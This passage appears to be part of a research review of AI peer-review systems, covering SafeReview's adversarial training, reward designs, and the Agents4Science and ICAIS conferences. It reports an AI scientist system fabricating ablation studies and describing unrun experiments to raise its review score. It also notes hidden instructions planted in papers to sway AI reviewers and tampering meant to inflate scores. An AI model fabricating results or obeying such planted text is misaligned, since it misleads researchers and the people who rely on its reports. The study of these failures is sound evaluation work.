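A reviewer may also be too easily satisfied because an author has added text meant to sway it. Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeReview*, train a reviewer to give a tampered paper the same review as the clean version. They alternate between two models for three rounds:

1. A second model learns to tamper with papers so that the current reviewer scores them higher.
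2. That model tampers with 500 NeurIPS submissions, half of which the conference had accepted.
3. The reviewer reviews the clean and the tampered version of each paper.
4. Training teaches the reviewer to prefer its clean-version review when it reads the tampered version. The updated reviewer then enters the next round.

The training minimizes

−log σ( β × log [π(y_c | x) / π_old(y_c | x)] − β × log [π(y_t | x) / π_old(y_t | x)] ).

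Here x is the tampered paper, y_c is the review of the clean version and y_t is the review of the tampered one. π is the probability that the reviewer writes a given review, π_old is the same probability at the start of the round, and σ and β play the same roles as in CycleResearcher's training. The loss falls as the reviewer becomes more likely to write y_c, and less likely to write y_t, than it was at the start of the round. The training treats y_c as the right answer even if that review was wrong.

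For comparison, Xin and colleagues trained another reviewer for only one round and tested both on papers tampered with by three different models. The rank correlation between reviewer and human scores was 0.34 to 0.36 without training, 0.34 to 0.35 after one round and 0.39 to 0.41 after three. The three-round reviewer's false acceptance rate was 1.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower than the one-round reviewer's in every test, but its false rejection rate was 4 points higher in one of them. Three rounds presumably mean more training in total, so the advantage may not come from the alternation.

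On clean papers, the reviewer improved too. The table covers 1,286 papers submitted to ICLR 2024.

| | False rejections | False acceptances | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.9% | 30.1% | 0.365 |
| After three rounds | 36.7% | 29.5% | 0.391 |

Balanced accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.67, mostly because the reviewer accepted more of the good papers. These rates don't show whether it became stricter or more lenient, because Xin and colleagues set a new cut-off for each reviewer, aiming to accept the top-scoring third of papers. If the conference accepted about a third of the papers, the rates imply that the reviewer accepted about 38% before training and 41% after. Both figures are above a third, presumably because of tied scores. The reviewer may therefore have rejected fewer good papers partly because it accepted more papers overall.

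The gain on clean papers is odd, since the target contains no information about quality. It might come from the conference's decisions, which an appendix lists among the signals used to build the training pairs. Chance may also have contributed. After training, the reviewer ranked one set of tampered papers slightly better than the clean ones (0.409 against 0.391), so differences of this size mean little.

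Training for steadiness can also make a reviewer harsher. With more training steps, the acceptance rate for tampered papers fell from 64% to 31%, slightly below the conference's rate of 34%. Xin and colleagues stopped training earlier, at 47.5%, because the ranking got worse after that.

They also tried rejecting every paper in which a detector found tampering. This cut false acceptances to 10.6% but rejected 88.1% of the good papers, compared with 33.7% for SafeReview. Every paper in this test contained tampering, so the detector's flags were correct, but the tampering hadn't made the research in the good papers any worse. A reviewer that rejects papers for looking machine-written makes the same kind of mistake.

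### What each reward pays for

Suppose a lenient reviewer accepts two papers, a sound one by an AI writer and a weak one by a human. A better reviewer would still accept the first but reject the second. The table shows what each verdict would earn, where 1 is the most a verdict can earn under that reward. It leaves out any part of a reward that doesn't depend on the verdict.

| | Accept sound AI paper | Reject sound AI paper | Accept weak human paper | Reject weak human paper |
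|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternReviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| REM-CTX | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ProReviewer | – | – | 0.78 | 1 |
| SafeReview | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rejection reward plus human anchor | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

InternReviewer and REM-CTX would receive the same reward whichever verdict followed the review. InternReviewer's reward indirectly encourages criticism of the weak human paper, because part of it measures how closely a review resembles the human reviews, which were presumably critical. That part can't be calculated for the AI-written paper, which has no human reviews.

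ProReviewer's reward includes a term for scoring close to the human average, equal to 1 minus one-ninth of the difference. If the human average for the weak paper is 4, rejecting it with a 4 earns 1, and accepting it with a 6 earns 0.78. This gives the reviewer a mild incentive to reject the weak paper, but it also requires human scores, which the AI-written paper lacks.

SafeReview would train the reviewer on tampered copies of both papers and favor the verdicts it gave the clean versions, so the training would reinforce both acceptances. Accepting the AI-written paper is correct, but the training would reinforce that verdict only because the reviewer had already reached it.

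Iacob and colleagues' objective does the reverse. The AI-written paper is in the rejection pool, and the weak human paper is in the anchor. If the pool holds as many papers as the weak half of the anchor, the reviewer gets the same reward for wrongly rejecting the sound AI-written paper as for rightly rejecting the weak human one.

None of the five rewards favors the right verdict on both papers, because none includes a human judgment of the AI-written paper, and combining them wouldn't add one.

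### Good criticism with the wrong verdict

A steady or well-argued reviewer may still be too lenient toward machine-written work. The developers of these alternatives trained and tested their reviewers on conference and journal papers, not on AI-written ones. If a reviewer prefers AI-written papers, as in the simulation by Li and colleagues, SafeReview's target preserves that preference, because the clean version is also machine-written. ProReviewer can catch a claim that contradicts the paper's tables, but an AI writer that invents its results can make the text and tables agree.

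Good criticism doesn't guarantee the right verdict either. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a reviewer called AIPR that made errors in both directions. AIPR gave a high score of 77 to a well-executed paper that was rejected after human reviewers found little new in the idea. It also marked down papers that the conference accepted for oral presentation. The gaps it criticized were real, and the human reviewers had often noticed them too but gave them less weight. Rewarding automated reviewers for rejecting papers would probably make the second kind of error more common.

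Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compared human reviews of 600 papers with those of five automated reviewers, using a language model to check each alleged flaw against the manuscript. Some automated reviewers found more of the critical flaws than people did. But only the human reviews scored differently for accepted and rejected papers on measures such as depth of analysis, so it was hard to tell whether a paper had been accepted from how thoroughly an automated reviewer criticized it.

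Ratings can be more informative, as they were for the three recent models that Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested. But people rated papers chosen for talks above those chosen for posters, and none of the three models did.

Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, tested more directly whether scores respond to evidence. They planted five wrong numbers in the text of each of 60 recent papers, contradicting the rest of the paper. Three Claude models quoted at least one of the wrong numbers in more than nine out of ten reviews, yet lowered their scores by at most about 3 points out of 100. The models may not have noticed the errors, since a review that only repeated a wrong number in its summary also counted as quoting it. Removing the experiments section and every table was a clearer test, and no model's average score fell by as much as 10 points.

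Developers could instead use pairs like these to reward a reviewer for scoring the intact paper above the damaged one. A reviewer could not get this reward by being harsh in general, which lowers both scores, or by recognizing machine-written text, since both versions have the same author. The reward would also work for AI-written papers that no human has judged. However, it would teach the reviewer to respond only to the kinds of damage that developers think to introduce, and a lack of new ideas is hard to introduce.

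## Agents4Science: a conference of AI-written papers screened by AI reviewers

Human judgments of AI-written papers are scarce, but Agents4Science, a one-day online conference held on October 22, 2025, produced a few dozen. Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI organized it and required every paper to have an AI as its main author. AI reviewers judged the papers first, whereas the workshop to which Sakana AI had submitted papers used human reviewers.

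Agents4Science allowed human co-authors to suggest ideas and check results, but expected the AI to produce the code, figures and text. Authors had to disclose how much of the work AI did at each of four stages, from developing the hypothesis to writing the manuscript. In 23% of the complete submissions, AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage.

Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe how the organizers narrowed the field:

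| | Papers left | Who made the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 315 | – |
| Complete | 253 | Organizers, who rejected 62 incomplete papers |
| Average AI score of 4.0 or more | 79 | Three language models |
| Accepted | 48 | Organizers, using the AI and human reviews |

A human expert read each of the 79 papers without seeing the AI reviews. The conference accepted 19% of the complete submissions. It had no rebuttal stage, so authors could not contest a review before the decision.

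### Three models with the same instructions

The AI reviewers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each scored every complete paper from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), following the NeurIPS 2025 guidelines for reviewers. The organizers had first tested the reviewers on anonymized papers from ICLR 2022 and 2025 and revised the instructions to raise the correlation between AI scores and average human scores. All three models then received the same prompt.

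| | Average score, all complete papers | Average distance from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The calibration favored instructions that ranked papers in the right order, whether the reviewer was strict or lenient. It could not have prevented the gap of nearly two points between GPT-5 and Gemini, because a correlation stays the same if a reviewer adds two points to every score. The models agreed moderately on the order, and their scores correlated at 0.48 on average, about as strongly as those of the two newer models that Baumann and colleagues compared.

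Bianchi and colleagues don't report how widely each model's scores varied. David Powers of Flinders University, who attended, says in the Science Media Centre's *First conference for entirely AI-authored research papers* that the models' score distributions differed markedly and that Gemini gave the vast majority of papers a 6. That can't be true of the complete papers as a whole. Gemini's average score for them was 4.23, so at most 65% could have got a 6, even if all the others got a 1.

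It may be true of the 79 papers that advanced. If Gemini gave nearly all of those a 6, its average distance of 2.73 from the human experts' scores means the experts' scores averaged about 3.3. The AI reviewers had given each of these papers an average of at least 4.0, though some drop is normal for papers selected for their high scores. GPT-5's closeness to the experts is weak evidence of good judgment, since a reviewer that gave all 79 papers a 3 might have come about as close.

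Gemini's high scores made the bar of 4.0 easier to reach. The three models' scores averaged 3.18, but without Gemini the average would have been 2.65. If the other two models each gave a paper a 3, a 6 from Gemini was enough to bring its average to 4.0.

### What the AI reviewers caught and missed

The AI reviewers were good at finding contradictions within a paper. All three noticed mismatches between one paper's abstract and its content, and one reviewer found a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. They sometimes made the same objection as the human expert, for example that a study's scope was too narrow. Kim and colleagues' AI reviewers raised some issues that no human had, but they likewise consider such reviewers a complement to human ones, not a substitute.

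The AI reviewers did worse at judging how much a paper mattered. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its experiments were unfinished or that its authors had reported only the favorable ones. According to *At a novel meeting, AI wrote and reviewed the papers!*, which reproduces a report from the magazine *Science*, an AI reviewer called a protein-design paper "profound", but a human reviewer found it an interesting proof of concept that left some questions open.

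Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, said in the Science News article *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". Those papers had all passed the AI screen, because human experts received only papers that did. Armin Chitizadeh of the University of Sydney, who attended the conference, similarly told the Science Media Centre that AI reviewers often overlooked a paper's core ideas and paid more attention to its surface.

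Other critics expected the opposite error. Before the conference, Chitizadeh worried that AI reviewers would fail to recognize real innovation and would undervalue unconventional writing. Karin Verspoor of RMIT University argued that language models are least reliable at the edge of current knowledge, where new research takes place. If they are right, the screen may have rejected some of the most original papers. The human reviews don't cover the rejected papers, so they can't be used to check this.

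*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a published paper, tries to improve its method and writes up the result. The team's submissions were rejected, and reviewers complained about small improvements, limited novelty, missing comparisons with other methods and thin theory. The team accepts all four complaints as fair, which carries some weight because rejected authors have reason to disagree.

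Their report also describes a problem that a stricter reviewer could make worse. During development, they had the system revise drafts in response to an AI reviewer. When that reviewer asked for more ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes), the system often fabricated them, and the paper's score went up. The developers also compared three newer papers with the code and found several descriptions of minor experiments that nobody had run, although the system's instructions prohibited this.

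Agents4Science used separate programs to look for some kinds of dishonesty. One searched the web for every reference, found all the references of 111 papers (44% of the complete submissions), and flagged at least one in each of the others. A flagged reference may still exist, since a search can miss it. Another program looked for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers and found them in two papers, neither of which the conference accepted. Agents4Science also lists the results of AI audits of the authors' code on its *Paper Submissions* page. Checks like these can catch a specific fault without making the reviewer harsher toward everything else.

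### The 174 papers that no human expert read

The AI reviewers rejected 174 complete papers, and no human expert checked any of them. The conference could therefore catch false acceptances but not false rejections. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when only patients who test positive get a more reliable follow-up test, so nobody learns how many sick patients the first test missed.

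Suppose the conference's final decisions on the 79 papers were right, so that the AI screen passed 48 good papers and 31 weak ones. Its error rates then depend on how many good papers were among the 174:

| Good papers among the 174 | False-rejection rate | False-acceptance rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15% | 0.92 |
| 17 | 26% | 16% | 0.79 |
| 35 | 42% | 18% | 0.70 |
| 106 | 69% | 31% | 0.50 |

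The records are equally consistent with an excellent screen and one that picked papers at random. The false-acceptance rate is between 15% and 18% unless the screen was very poor, but the false-rejection rate could be almost anything.

A developer who trains a new reviewer on these records would have 31 examples in which the AI reviewers were too lenient and none in which they were too strict. The 48 confirmed acceptances would train the new reviewer to keep accepting similar papers, but not to accept anything the old reviewers rejected. If the developer labels the 174 unread papers as bad, the new reviewer would also learn to repeat any false rejections among them. If it then screens the next conference in the same way, nobody will discover its false rejections either.

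The rejection pool of Iacob and colleagues has the same weakness and lacks the human check that Agents4Science had. The pool's rule would count all 79 of the conference's papers as deserving rejection, although the organizers accepted 61% of them after expert review.

### Sampling the rejected papers

The organizers could have closed the gap by sending a random sample of the rejected papers to the experts. Suppose they had drawn 40 of the 174 and mixed them with the other 79, so that the experts could not tell which papers the AI reviewers had turned down. If 4 of the 40 deserved acceptance, each of those would stand for 174/40 = 4.35 papers, and the estimate would be about 17 good papers among the 174. The false-rejection rate would be

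17 / (48 + 17) = 26%.

A sample of 40 gives only a rough answer. The true number of good papers could be from about 6 to 39, and the false-rejection rate from 11% to 45%. The sample would require 50% more expert reviews, but it would be enough to show that the screen is neither flawless nor worthless.

Most of the wrongly rejected papers probably scored just below the bar, so sampling more heavily from that range would be more efficient. Suppose 40 of the 174 papers scored between 3.5 and 4.0. The organizers could send the experts 20 of those and 20 of the other 134. Each sampled paper from the borderline group would then count as 2 papers, and each of the others as 6.7. A developer who trains a reviewer on the results would need to use the same weights, or the reviewer will overestimate how often rejected papers are good.

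The experts would make mistakes too, so they would approve some rejected papers even if the AI reviewers judged as well as people do. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the second human committee accepted 17% of the papers that the first had rejected. Finding 4 good papers among 40 rejected ones (10%) would therefore not show that the AI reviewers were worse than human reviewers. Having two experts assess each paper would make the estimate more reliable.

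Matthew Gombolay of the Georgia Institute of Technology has proposed a larger experiment, which Smithsonian magazine describes in *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I*. An existing conference would randomly assign each paper to human or AI review, and researchers would later see which type of review had led to more breakthroughs. This could measure the long-term value of AI review, but breakthroughs are rare and take years to recognize. The sample would produce results within weeks, and someone could still take it from Agents4Science because the conference has made all submissions and reviews public.

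### A conference where people decided on every paper

The First International Conference on AI Scientists, ICAIS 2025, took submissions from both AI and human authors. Three AI reviewers, including one developed in the SafeReview project, assessed every paper, and a human expert made the final decision on each. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), who describe the conference's submission platform in *AiraXiv*, report that the conference accepted 26 of 82 AI-generated papers (32%) and 16 of 32 human-written ones (50%).

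Because every paper received a decision, one can calculate how many good papers any cut-off in the AI score would exclude and how many weak ones it would let through. The median AI score was above 4.5 for papers that the experts accepted and about 3.0 for those they rejected. Rejecting papers that scored below 3.0 would have spared the experts about half of the weak ones. A cut-off of 4.5 could have excluded up to half of the good ones.

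The AI scores had an AUC of 0.78, where guessing would give 0.5. This figure would be too high if the experts saw the AI scores before they decided. It also allows a rough guess at how many good papers went unread by experts at Agents4Science. In the model behind d′, an AUC of 0.78 corresponds to a d′ of 1.1. If a screen that accurate passed 79 of 253 papers, and 48 of those were good, it would have turned down about 35 good papers among the other 174. More than 40% of the papers worth accepting would then have been turned down without an expert reading them. The same calculation implies that a third of all the complete submissions were good, close to the 32% of AI-generated papers that ICAIS accepted. The guess assumes that the two conferences had similar standards and that their AI reviewers ranked papers equally well.

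ICAIS also offers some evidence on self-preference. Its AI reviewers gave AI-generated papers lower average scores than human-written ones, among both accepted and rejected papers. Pan and colleagues conclude that the reviewers did not systematically favor machine-written text. The AI-generated papers in each group may have been weaker, or the reviewers may have marked them down for their writing style.

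### Rules at other venues

In August 2026, the Agents4Science website, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025*, still showed only the 2025 edition. Lossfunk, a research group, and the Indian university BITS Pilani took up the idea and organized the Conference for AI Scientists (CAISc), an online event scheduled for July 2026. CAISc 2026's *Call For Papers* divides submissions into two tracks. Programs check solutions to problems with verifiable answers, such as packing shapes into the smallest space, while a panel of AI reviewers assesses papers on open-ended questions. Human experts make the final evaluation in both tracks. If they read the papers the AI panel rates poorly as well as those it rates highly, the conference will be able to count both the good papers the panel marked down and the weak ones it approved.

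Submissions to Claw4S's *Conference for Claws*, a competition that carries the Stanford and Princeton names, had to be programs instead of papers and were due in April 2026. An AI agent runs each program from start to finish and scores it, and human chairs verify the outcome. It is hard to invent an experiment when the reviewer repeats it.

*Workshop on End-to-End Autonomous Scientific Research with Robot and AI Scientists* (AutoResearch 2026), a proposal for a NeurIPS 2026 workshop, offers authors an AI review in addition to the human ones and leaves every decision to human chairs. It also mentions the AI Scientists Conference, where AI agents run the whole reviewing process. Without a human check on either accepted or rejected papers, such a conference can't measure how often it accepts bad papers or rejects good ones.

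The published rules of these venues do not reward rejecting papers. The calibration at Agents4Science favored agreement with human rankings, and AutoResearch 2026 proposed a prize for the best AI review. Its organizers also planned to publish the AI reviews alongside the human reviews and the decisions. If they included rejected papers, developers would have examples of AI reviewers being too strict as well as too lenient, but only for papers whose authors had agreed to an AI review.
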